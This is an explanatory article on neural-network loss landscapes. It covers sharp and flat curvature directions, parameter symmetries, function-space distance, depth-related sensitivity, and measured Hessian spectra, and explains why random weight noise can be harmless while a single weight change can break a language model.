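# Sharp and flat directions in neural network loss landscapes, and sensitivity to tiny weight changes

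## Weights, behaviour and two ways to measure change

A neural network is a function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. The loss landscape is the network's error, or loss, viewed as a surface over that space. Its shape is relevant to how training proceeds and to how much a trained network's behaviour changes when its weights change.

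In experiments, large language models have withstood small random changes to every weight but failed after a change to just one. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the roughly seven billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B. They established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions at that scale left the model's score on a safety test unchanged. Moves of equal length in the worst direction they could find ruined the model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model stopped producing sensible text.

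Changing each of seven billion weights by about 0.01 moves the network a total distance, by Pythagoras, of about 0.01 × √7,000,000,000, or 840. Zeroing one weight moves the network only by the size of that weight, which would have to be 840 to match. Weights in language models are mostly well below 1.

### Weights, layers and training

The simplest layered network is the multilayer perceptron. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the next layer's input.

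A transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a stack of layers with two parts each. The attention part mixes information between positions in the text, and a small perceptron then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to a list of numbers passed from layer to layer, so a value that appears in an early layer can remain until the last one. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) studies, among other models, OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion weights in 16 such layers.

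A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. When Yu and colleagues removed one weight, perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, which means the loss rose from about 1.7 to 7.1.

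Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each training step moves every weight slightly downhill. A setting called the learning rate controls how far. Pre-training does this on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained weights on narrower data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares two common ways to do this. Supervised fine-tuning makes a fixed set of example answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better ones more probable.

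Fine-tuning need not train all the weights. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original matrices frozen and adds to each chosen matrix the product of two thin ones. Training changes only the thin matrices. The adapters of Subramanian and colleagues had 2.1 million trained parameters, equal to 0.16% of OLMo-1B's total, but still updated every entry in the attention matrices.

### Displacement in weights, distance in outputs

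Write θ₀ for the weights before a change and θ₁ for the weights after it. The parameter displacement is the difference Δ = θ₁ − θ₀, and its usual measure is Euclidean length:

‖Δ‖ = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²)

Anyone who has the two files of weights can compute this without running either network.

Function distance is a matter of outputs. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, feed the same N inputs to both networks and average the squared difference between what comes out:

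D(θ₀, θ₁) ≈ (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ, θ₀) − f(xᵢ, θ₁)|²

On the small image classifiers they studied, a few hundred inputs were enough to estimate the distance to within a few percent.

Squared difference suits a network that outputs quantities. For one that outputs probabilities, Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, name the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the natural choice. For two distributions p and q over possible outputs y,

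KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and after fine-tuning it gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51. Because the order matters, KL divergence isn't strictly a distance. Shenfeld and colleagues put the original model first.

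Some sense of scale comes from Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They estimated the KL divergence between many pairs of language models on 10,000 text passages, in bits per byte of text. Fine-tuned models differed from their parents by a median of 0.40, and models of unrelated types by 2.2. Copies of one small model that differed only in the random seed for training came out around 0.1 apart. Those copies were a different family from the fine-tuned models, so the comparison is rough, but it is suggestive: training from separate random starts leads to quite separate points in weight space, and yet the outputs can end up closer than those of a parent and its fine-tuned child. (Part of the reason is that many rearrangements of a network's weights leave its function untouched.)

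KL divergence is also useful because it limits how much a test score can change. *TMS* (2026) shows that on any test with marks from 0 to 1, the expected score changes by at most the average of √(2 × KL) over the test's prompts. A divergence of 0.0002 on every prompt caps the change at two percentage points, and a divergence of 0.02 caps it at twenty. At 0.5 or above, the bound rules nothing out. The divergence is measured over complete answers and accumulates token by token, so the cap loosens quickly as answers get longer.

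Function distance measures change only on the inputs included in the average. A distance of zero means that the two networks agree on those inputs, but they may disagree greatly on others. For example, two language models could match on every news article and differ on every computer program, and a researcher who sampled only news would find no change. Kishino and colleagues found that different random samples from one text collection gave very similar KL estimates, but they didn't examine what happens when the kind of text changes.

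A change in behaviour measured on one set of inputs may be a poor guide to the change on another. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured KL divergence on the fine-tuning data and compared it with how much two models lost of their ability to follow instructions and solve mathematics problems. More divergence went with more forgetting for one training set, but for a biomedical one the correlation with loss of instruction-following was often negative. Each correlation came from six runs, which is too few to trust its exact size.

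### Four meanings of a "small" change

Papers describe changes to a network as "small" in at least four senses, and the same change can be small in one sense and large in another.

A change may be small in the sense that it involves few weights. Yu and colleagues made the smallest possible edit by this measure, changing a single weight. Their comparison shows that the number of weights changed is a poor guide to the effect, since zeroing 7,000 other very large weights at once raised perplexity only from 5.67 to 6.08. Low-rank adapters show that the number of trained values can also differ from the number of weights changed.

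A weight change may involve few bits, the binary digits in which a computer stores each weight. Flipping one bit changes one weight by an amount that depends on the bit's place. In an eight-bit whole number, the last bit is worth 1 and the first is worth 128. Most random flips do little, though *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports single flips that wreck a small language model.

A drastic change to one weight can have a shorter Euclidean length than tiny changes to many weights. In a network with seven billion weights, each of size 0.02, shrinking every weight by 1% gives a displacement of about 17, while setting a single weight to zero gives a displacement of 0.02.

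A weight change can also be measured relative to the size of the weights. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) argues for this measure on the grounds that shifting weights by one unit has little effect if they are much larger than one, but may be catastrophic if they are much smaller. Bernstein and colleagues give a simpler example, a "network" that multiplies its input by two numbers, f(x) = a·b·x. If a is 100 and b is 0.01, the output equals the input. Adding 0.01 to a changes the output by one part in ten thousand, while adding 0.01 to b doubles it. Both changes have a Euclidean length of 0.01, but the relative change is 0.01% for a and 100% for b. Bernstein and colleagues therefore measure the change in each layer relative to the size of that layer's weights.

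Measuring a weight change relative to the size of the weights makes changes comparable across layers or networks with different scales. To distinguish between two directions with the same relative change, one also needs the curvature of the loss.

### Sharp and flat directions

Close to a given setting of the weights, calculus supplies an estimate of the loss after a move Δ, which Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, use to study how curvature affects training:

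L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The term gᵀΔ is the gradient g, or slope, times the step Δ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j measures how fast the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. For seven billion weights, the matrix has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Align, Then Correct* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, treats it as too large to compute and uses approximations.

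Fortunately the Hessian is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … along which it acts as ordinary multiplication: Huᵢ = λᵢuᵢ. The number λᵢ is an eigenvalue, and it is the curvature of the loss in direction uᵢ. Any move can be split into components c₁, c₂, … along these directions. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and what remains is

rise in loss ≈ ½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …)

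squared length of the move = c₁² + c₂² + …

The sums for the change in loss and for the squared length of the weight change use the same components, but only the sum for the loss multiplies each one by a curvature. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the loss changes.

A direction is sharp when its eigenvalue is large and flat when its eigenvalue is close to zero. Kalra and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Hessian sharpness because it determines the largest rise in loss that a step of a given length can cause.

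If a minimum has curvature 100 in one direction and 0.001 in another, a step of 0.1 in the sharp direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same step in the flat direction raises it by 0.000005. For a rise of 0.5 in the flat direction, the step length s must satisfy ½ × 0.001 × s² = 0.5, so s is about 31.6, or about 316 times as long as the sharp step.

If the one sharp direction is combined with 999,999 flat ones, on average only a millionth of a random step's squared length falls along the sharp one. The average curvature along a random step is (100 + 999.999)/1,000,000, or about 0.0011, so the step has to be around 30 units long before the loss rises by 0.5. A step of 0.1 along the sharp direction raises the loss by the same amount. A few sharp directions among very many flat ones would therefore be enough to produce the pattern Chen and colleagues found, in which random moves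 are harmless but chosen moves of the same length are not.

These special directions usually combine many weights. The second-order change in loss from setting a single weight w to zero is half of w² times its diagonal entry in the Hessian. Removing two weights together adds a cross term, so a pair can be important even when neither weight is important alone. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that an edit to only a few weights may still coincide with a direction of high curvature if the curvature is concentrated on those weights. Changing few weights helps avoid such directions mainly when the dominant curvature is spread over many others.

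### Where the approximation gives out

The gradient term can be dropped only if the network is at a minimum. Methods for quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) generally assume this, and *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) states it as a step in its derivation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, also assume it for the late phase of pre-training. A small remaining slope is harmless over short steps but matters over long ones. For example, a slope of 0.01 along the flat direction above, followed for 31.6 units, shifts the loss by 0.32, not much less than the curvature does. A minimum is also specific to one loss on one set of data, so weights at a minimum for web text may well not be at one for arithmetic.

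Large weight changes also leave the region where any local estimate is reliable. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) tested an even simpler estimate, which uses only slopes, on low-rank fine-tuning of models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The estimated changes in the models' margins on individual facts correlated with the actual changes at 0.974 or higher, but predictions of forgetting based on the estimate failed. In the smallest model, making it forget a fact took weight changes far outside the region where the researchers had checked the estimate.

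Chen and colleagues use the word "basin" for a region around a model's weights in which its benchmark scores stay almost constant and beyond which they collapse. Inside the basin, the wording of answers often changed while the final answer stayed right, and measures based on the model's probabilities varied smoothly where the scores didn't change at all. Whether a model inside its basin counts as changed therefore depends on how sensitive the measure is.

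A model's behaviour can also change while its average loss stays the same. Suppose a model is asked two questions, each with two possible answers. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.5 on the second, and a change to its weights swaps these probabilities. Its average loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence between its outputs before and after the change averages about 0.44 over the two questions.

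Function distance has a second-order expansion as well, which Dhawan and colleagues write as

D(θ₀, θ₁) ≈ ½ ΔᵀGΔ

There is no gradient term because the distance is at its minimum, zero, when the weights haven't changed. For KL divergence, G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to each combination of weight changes. Behaviour on the chosen inputs therefore has sharp and flat directions in the same sense as loss. Dhawan and colleagues also found that even the exact second-order version could work poorly for preserving old skills while a network learned new tasks.

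Knowing how far the weights moved is only sometimes enough to draw a conclusion about behaviour. Starting from a minimum, and within the range where the second-order expansion is accurate, a weight change Δ raises the loss by at most ½ λ‖Δ‖², where λ is the largest curvature. If λ is 100, a displacement of 0.1 gives an informative upper bound of 0.5, but a displacement of 840 gives a bound of about 35 million, which is too large to be useful. Distance gives no useful lower bound when some directions are nearly flat, because the weights can move a long way in those directions while the network behaves as before. A firmer conclusion requires knowing how a real network's curvature is distributed and in which direction the weights moved.

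## What theory says about weight distance and function change

Two settings of a network's weights can be far apart and compute exactly the same function, or very close together and compute very different functions. Both facts follow from how networks are built, and small examples can prove them.

### Long moves that change nothing

Reordering hidden units is the simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its function. Each hidden unit computes one of a layer's numbers and has its own incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer adds up the contributions of all the units, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Swapping two units along with their weights therefore gives a different point in weight space but the same output for every input. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, or about 10¹⁵⁸. If the weights are independent random numbers centred on zero, thoroughly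 shuffling the units of a network with one hidden layer moves it by about √2 times the length of its whole weight vector, which is about as far as replacing every weight with a new random one.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function or loss unchanged. Rescaling matters most for curvature. It arises in networks that use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For any positive c, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged.

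Take a network with two weights:

f(x) = a·max(0, wx)

Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is half the squared error, which for positive w is ½(aw − 1)². The settings (w, a) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have aw = 1, so they have zero loss and give the same output for every input. They are √(9² + 0.9²), or about 9.04, apart, which is more than six times the length of the weight vector (1, 1).

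The curvature, however, does change. Wherever aw = 1, the Hessian has a² and w² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are a² + w² and 0. The largest curvature is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The zero eigenvalue is for the direction along the curve aw = 1, where the network's function does not change. No version of this network is flatter than (1, 1), because a² + w² is never less than 2aw, but a version can be arbitrarily sharp.

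### Sharpness depends on the parameterisation

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made this into a general argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second layer's by α divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's block by α². Unless the Hessian at the minimum is zero, some choice of α makes its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, the same kind of rescaling can inflate many eigenvalues at once. They were challenging the idea that flat minima do better on unseen data. If every minimum can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions, raw sharpness can't explain why some networks do better on unseen data than others.

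Rescaling also undermines two other definitions of flatness. The first is the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays within ε of its minimum. For these networks that volume is infinite at every minimum, because the region extends forever along the rescaling curve, so it cannot distinguish one minimum from another. The second is the highest loss within a fixed radius of the minimum. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its length equals the radius, so the search region includes a network whose first layer is all zeros, which gives the same output for every input. They could not construct a similar failure for a version that searches only a random subspace.

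The second part of their argument concerns the choice of coordinates. A programmer could store the cube root η of a weight w, with w = η³, and obtain exactly the same family of functions. At a minimum of the loss, the curvature in η is the curvature in w times the square of dw/dη. That factor is 9 for w = 1 and 0.0009 for w = 0.001. A suitable choice of coordinates can thus reverse which of two minima is flatter.

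### Correcting for scale

One correction is to measure each weight change as a fraction of that weight. In the two-weight network, if w grows by a fraction u and a by a fraction v, the output becomes (1 + u)(1 + v) at either setting, and the largest curvature in terms of u and v is 2 at both. Adaptive sharpness uses this correction. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) describes adaptive sharpness and then extends it. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves that a related measure is unaffected by rescaling layers or single units.

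Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) answer the objection that sharpness depends on the choice of coordinates in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. The Hessian's eigenvalues depend on a metric, a rule for measuring the length of a step. Researchers usually use Euclidean length and forget to convert it when they change coordinates. If they convert both the metric G and the Hessian H, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H at a minimum don't change. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) contains a similar objection, that Dinh and colleagues compared two versions of a model using one fixed space when each version should have had its own.

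This answer works for the cube roots but doesn't resolve the rescaling example. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two points in the same coordinates, and under Euclidean length their curvatures remain 2 and 100.01. Kristiadi and colleagues leave such symmetries to later work.

They also leave open which metric to use. The Fisher matrix, which gives the curvature of the KL divergence, is a natural candidate. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that sharpness defined with this matrix stays the same under smooth changes that preserve the function. But G⁻¹ exists only if every direction affects the outputs. This condition fails in networks with more weights than they need, as Kristiadi and colleagues point out, and even in the two-weight network. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal, but then the metric no longer measures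 only change in the outputs.

Transformers have even larger symmetries. In the original form of attention, two weight matrices, for "queries" and "keys", affect the output only through their product, so multiplying the first by any invertible matrix can be undone in the second. If queries and keys have 128 entries each, every attention head has 128², or 16,384, independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Many newer models rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which leaves fewer such directions. Adaptive sharpness corrects for the scaling of individual weights but misses most of these directions. Da Silva and colleagues therefore treat all equivalent settings as a single point and measure sharpness among those points, though in practice they have to approximate it.

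Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer's matrix raises the scores of all possible tokens equally, so the probabilities computed from them don't change. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that one flatness measure grows without limit under this symmetry. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure that stays the same when layers are rescaled but can change under non-linear changes of coordinates. None of these measures is unaffected by every change of this kind, and even one that handled every symmetry would still need interpretation. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) used two scale-adjusted measures and often found the better-performing image classifiers in the sharper minima.

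Weight distance needs the same correction as sharpness. For networks with one hidden layer, *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) splits a small weight change into two components, one along the weight settings that compute the same function and one perpendicular to them. To first order, only the perpendicular component changes the function. For example, if the output is the product of two weights that both equal 1, the changes (+0.1, −0.1) and (+0.1, +0.1) have the same length, but the first moves the output from 1 to 0.99 and the second moves it to 1.21.

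### Short moves that change a lot

Depth can turn small weight changes into large output changes. Suppose a network is a chain of 100 layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight equal to 1. Raising every weight by 1% moves the weights a Euclidean distance of only 0.1, but it raises the output by about 170%, since 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70. Raising half of the weights by 1% and lowering the other half by 1% moves them the same distance but lowers the output by only about 0.5%.

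Bernstein and colleagues prove a bound of this form for multilayer perceptrons. With L layers, weight matrices W₁ to W_L and changes ΔW₁ to ΔW_L, the relative change in the output for any non-zero input is at most

(κ²β/α)ᴸ × [(1 + ‖ΔW₁‖/‖W₁‖) × … × (1 + ‖ΔW_L‖/‖W_L‖) − 1]

The term in square brackets describes the same compounding as in the chain of single weights. A relative change of 1% in each of 100 layers makes this term 1.70. The factor in front comes from the theorem's two assumptions. The first is that the nonlinear function's output is between α and β times as long as its input, and that the difference between two outputs is between α and β times as long as the difference between their inputs. The second is that none of the original matrices, changed matrices or matrices of changes stretches one direction more than κ times as much as another.

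The 170% figure holds only if the front factor is 1, which requires β = α and κ = 1, so that every matrix stretches all directions equally. If κ²β/α is even 1.1, the front factor over 100 layers is about 13,800, and the bound on the relative change is around 2.3 million percent, which is so large that it rules out almost nothing.

The assumptions also exclude some important cases. ReLU outputs zero when all its inputs are negative, so no positive α exists. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this and model ReLU by setting α = β = ½. κ is infinite for a change to a single weight, which affects only one direction of a matrix, and for a low-rank adapter, whose change to a large matrix is zero in most directions. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a little noise in the updates makes κ finite, but an enormous κ still makes the bound useless. The theorem is therefore of little help with single-weight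 removal, bit flips or LoRA.

Experiments give some support to this description of how damage grows with depth. Bernstein and colleagues trained perceptrons of 2 and 16 layers to recognise handwritten digits, then moved every layer along its gradient by the same relative amount. The 16-layer network's loss grew roughly exponentially with the size of the move, while the 2-layer network's loss grew much more mildly. Unlike transformers, neither network had connections that let a signal skip layers. The researchers guess that such connections make a network behave as if it were less deep.

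Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied how a small random disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes through a very wide network with random weights. They computed a stretch factor χ, the average growth in the disturbance's squared length per layer, which is determined by the spread of the weights and biases. When χ is above 1, the network is in a chaotic phase, where nearby signals separate, and when χ is below 1, it is in an ordered phase, where they merge. With χ = 1.1, a disturbance would become about 117 times as long over 100 layers, provided it stayed small enough for the estimate to apply. With χ = 0.9, it would shrink to about 0.5% of its original length. Simulations with 1,000 units per layer closely matched the predictions.

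Poole and colleagues varied the inputs and kept the weights fixed, but changing an early layer's weights also disturbs that layer's activations, and the later layers propagate the disturbance in the same way. Depth therefore amplifies small changes in some networks and damps them in others. The theory describes networks with random weights, and training moves the weights away from these, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether a trained network amplifies or damps small changes.

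### Random and worst-case directions

Suppose a network has a billion weights and sits at a minimum where 100 eigenvalues of the Hessian equal 100 and all the rest are zero. As in the earlier example with one sharp direction among a million, the average curvature along a random direction is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by their number:

(100 × 100) / 1,000,000,000 = 0.00001

This is ten million times smaller than the worst case. A random step now has to be about 316 long, or 0.01 per weight, to raise the loss by 0.5, while a step in the worst direction only has to be 0.1 long.

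Trying more random directions does not help find the worst perturbation. The share of a random step's squared length that falls in the 100 sharp directions is a sum of 100 small independent contributions, so it varies by only about 14% from one random direction to the next. The chance that this share reaches even 1% is less than one in 10¹,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰. If a language model passes a noise test with a thousand harmless random perturbations, that is good evidence about the next random perturbation but almost no evidence about the worst one.

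Training does not move the weights in random directions. Near a minimum, the gradient is the Hessian times the displacement from that minimum, so it has no component along directions of zero curvature. In the example, every gradient step on the original loss lies in the span of the 100 sharp directions. Fine-tuning uses a different loss, whose gradient may point in other directions, but there is no reason to expect it to be random.

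Published figures for average and worst-case sharpness are easy to misread because the two measures can move the weights by very different distances. Da Silva and colleagues define average sharpness using noise of standard deviation ρ on each weight, and worst-case sharpness using a step of total length ρ. Near a minimum, the average measure tracks the sum of the eigenvalues and the worst-case measure tracks the largest. For the network above, the average figure would be 100 times larger than the worst-case one, only because the noise moves the network about 31,600 times as far.

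### Minima with exactly zero curvature

Symmetries and a shortage of training data both create directions with exactly zero curvature. MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, write the Hessian as the sum of two matrices. One, the Gauss–Newton matrix, depends on how each output responds to each weight. The other vanishes when the network fits its training data exactly under a loss such as squared error. The Hessian then has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are target numbers in the training data. A network with a billion weights that exactly fits a million target numbers therefore has at least 999 million directions of zero curvature. Large language models don't fit their training text exactly, so this count doesn't directly apply to them.

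Zero curvature doesn't mean that the loss is constant. If the loss in some direction is s⁴, its second derivative at s = 0 is zero, yet a step of length 1 raises the loss by 1. The Hessian can't distinguish this from a direction in which the loss never changes. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded, can. It considers a bounded region around the minimum and the volume V(ε) of settings there whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. For small ε,

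V(ε) ≈ c × εʳ × (log 1/ε)ᵐ⁻¹

where c is a constant, m is a whole number and r is the learning coefficient. A direction of positive curvature contributes ½ to r, a direction where the loss grows as s⁴ contributes ¼, and a direction where the loss is constant contributes nothing. With ε = 0.0001, a loss of s² stays within the limit over a width of 0.02, and a loss of s⁴ over a width of 0.2.

The learning coefficient r also avoids the objections of Dinh and colleagues. Volumes within a bounded region are finite, and smooth invertible changes of coordinates do not affect r. In the two-weight network, r is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

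The theory matters most at singular points, where a minimum is not shaped like the usual bowl or smooth valley. According to Dong and Cheng, these include points where a unit's incoming or outgoing weights vanish, or where two units become copies of each other. For example, if the two-weight network has no ReLU and its target is 0, the loss is ½(aw)², which is zero everywhere on the lines w = 0 and a = 0. Where the lines cross, every second derivative is zero. Moving from there along either line changes nothing, but moving both weights by s raises the loss by ½s⁴. Here r is again ½, and m is 2 because the two lines cross.

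Because r summarises the volume over all directions together, it doesn't show whether a particular weight change was in one of the harmless directions.

### Flat for the loss, not for the function

Moving the weights along a flat direction of the training loss can still change the function a lot. Consider a model f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a training set in which x₂ is always zero. The training loss doesn't depend on w₂, so it is perfectly flat in that direction. Adding 100 to w₂ changes no output on the training set, but it raises the output for the input (0, 1) by 100.

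Zhao and colleagues separate changes that preserve the output on all possible inputs from changes that preserve only the loss, or only the output on some of the data. Permutation and rescaling preserve the output on all inputs. The Hessian of the training loss has a zero eigenvalue for either kind of change, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

Trained networks can differ in this way. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Different random starts led to six distinct solutions, all of which solve the task. The solutions fall into two families that compute different functions over the rest of the input space.

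Confidence can also hide a model's sensitivity to weight changes. For a yes-or-no prediction made with probability p, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A model that is confident on its training examples may therefore have a flat training loss even if changing the weights moves its raw scores a good deal. The same movement would add about 25 times as much curvature on an input where p is 0.5. MacDonald and colleagues list this second derivative among the factors that weaken the link between the curvature of the loss and a network's sensitivity to its inputs. Another factor is that the Gauss–Newton matrix doesn't include the first layer's response to its input.

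### What theory can bound

In small cases, theory can determine whether two networks are equivalent without running them. Theiss and colleagues give an exact test for whether the symmetries in their catalogue connect two ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each unit switches on at some boundary in the input space. For each boundary, the test takes the units that share it, multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by the length of its incoming weights, and adds up the results. The networks are equivalent if these totals and the remaining linear part match.

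For deep networks, theory gives upper limits on how much a weight change can alter the function, but these guarantee a small effect only for very small weight changes. Even in the ideal case of the bound by Bernstein and colleagues, guaranteeing that the output of a 100-layer perceptron changes by no more than 10% requires keeping the relative change in every layer below about 0.095%. A larger change may be harmless, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Theory gives no corresponding lower limit, because the symmetries allow the weights to move any distance without changing the function.

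Only measurement can supply the eigenvalues of a particular trained network, or the share of a particular update that falls along its sharp directions.

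## Measured curvature: many flat directions and a few sharp ones

Measurements on trained networks broadly match the earlier examples, in that most directions in weight space have little curvature and a few have a lot. In image classifiers, the number of sharp directions is often close to the number of classes. Language models can have thousands of sharp directions, and the curvature then declines gradually, with no obvious point at which the directions become flat.

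### Estimating eigenvalues without the full matrix

Although the Hessian of a large network is too big to store, researchers can estimate its eigenvalues, because they only need to multiply the matrix by chosen vectors. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, so two gradients are enough to approximate it:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, apply this formula to models spread over many processors. If the step ε is too small, rounding errors are larger than the difference between the two gradients. If it is too large, the curvature changes over the length of the step. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, a few large eigenvalues were clearly separate from the rest when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01, that separation disappeared and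 the spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues) looked like that of a random matrix.

The Lanczos method uses such products to estimate the spectrum of H. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, removes any component along the vectors it already has, and repeats the process with the result. After m steps, it has compressed H into an m × m matrix small enough for ordinary software to handle. Each eigenvalue of this matrix represents a group of eigenvalues of H, and the method also estimates the fraction of H's eigenvalues in that group. For example, if that fraction is 0.0001 for the eigenvalue 0.5 in a network with a million weights, about 100 directions have curvature near 0.5.

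The largest eigenvalues emerge first. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so ten steps reach only about a hundredth of the largest. With 1,200 steps, Meterez and colleagues reached eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest, and the stored vectors took up about 750 gigabytes.

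### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

For small networks, every eigenvalue of the Hessian can be computed without approximation. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) did this for a network with two hidden layers and about 5,000 weights. At the end of training, nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero, and a handful were much larger. These two groups are usually called the bulk and the outliers.

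To find out what determines the number of outliers, Sagun and colleagues generated artificial data in k clusters and trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units to tell the clusters apart. For ReLU networks with k set to 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, exactly k eigenvalues lay above the visible gap. Other set-ups gave messier counts, which depended partly on how outliers were defined. With five clusters and a smooth function in place of ReLU, cutting the list of eigenvalues at the largest gap gave 2 outliers, while cutting it at the largest ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues gave 17.

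Sagun and colleagues trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on the same 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Unlike adding classes, adding weights barely changed the large eigenvalues, and only the bulk grew. If the large eigenvalues stay the same while the number of weights grows sevenfold, their contribution to the curvature along a random direction falls to a seventh. A larger network can therefore withstand random noise of a given length better than a smaller one and still be just as sensitive in its worst direction.

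Some eigenvalues were negative even after the loss had nearly stopped falling, so the networks had not quite reached a minimum. The negative values were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers.

### Why classifiers have about one sharp direction per class

The outliers come mainly from the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, an average over training examples that contains the derivatives of the network's raw class scores, or logits, with respect to its weights. Such an average has a large eigenvalue when many examples share a component. Suppose 1,000 examples each contribute a vector in a million-dimensional space, made up of the same component of length 1 plus a random component of length 1. If each vector is multiplied by its own transpose, the average of the resulting matrices has one eigenvalue near 1 and 999 near 0.001. Ten classes, each with its own shared component, would give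 ten outliers.

In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, Papyan (2019) found this structure in real image classifiers. Papyan centred and weighted the derivatives, then grouped them by the image's true class and by the class whose score they describe, which gives 100 groups when there are ten classes. The group averages for any one true class lay close together, and the ten class centres alone predicted the ten dominant outliers, though the estimates were slightly too low. The experiments covered three network designs (VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet40), three datasets of small images, 20 training-set sizes and 100 learning rates, for a total of 18,000 training runs. On the larger ImageNet dataset, clustering by true class appeared only after about 10 passes through the training data for one network and 18 for another.

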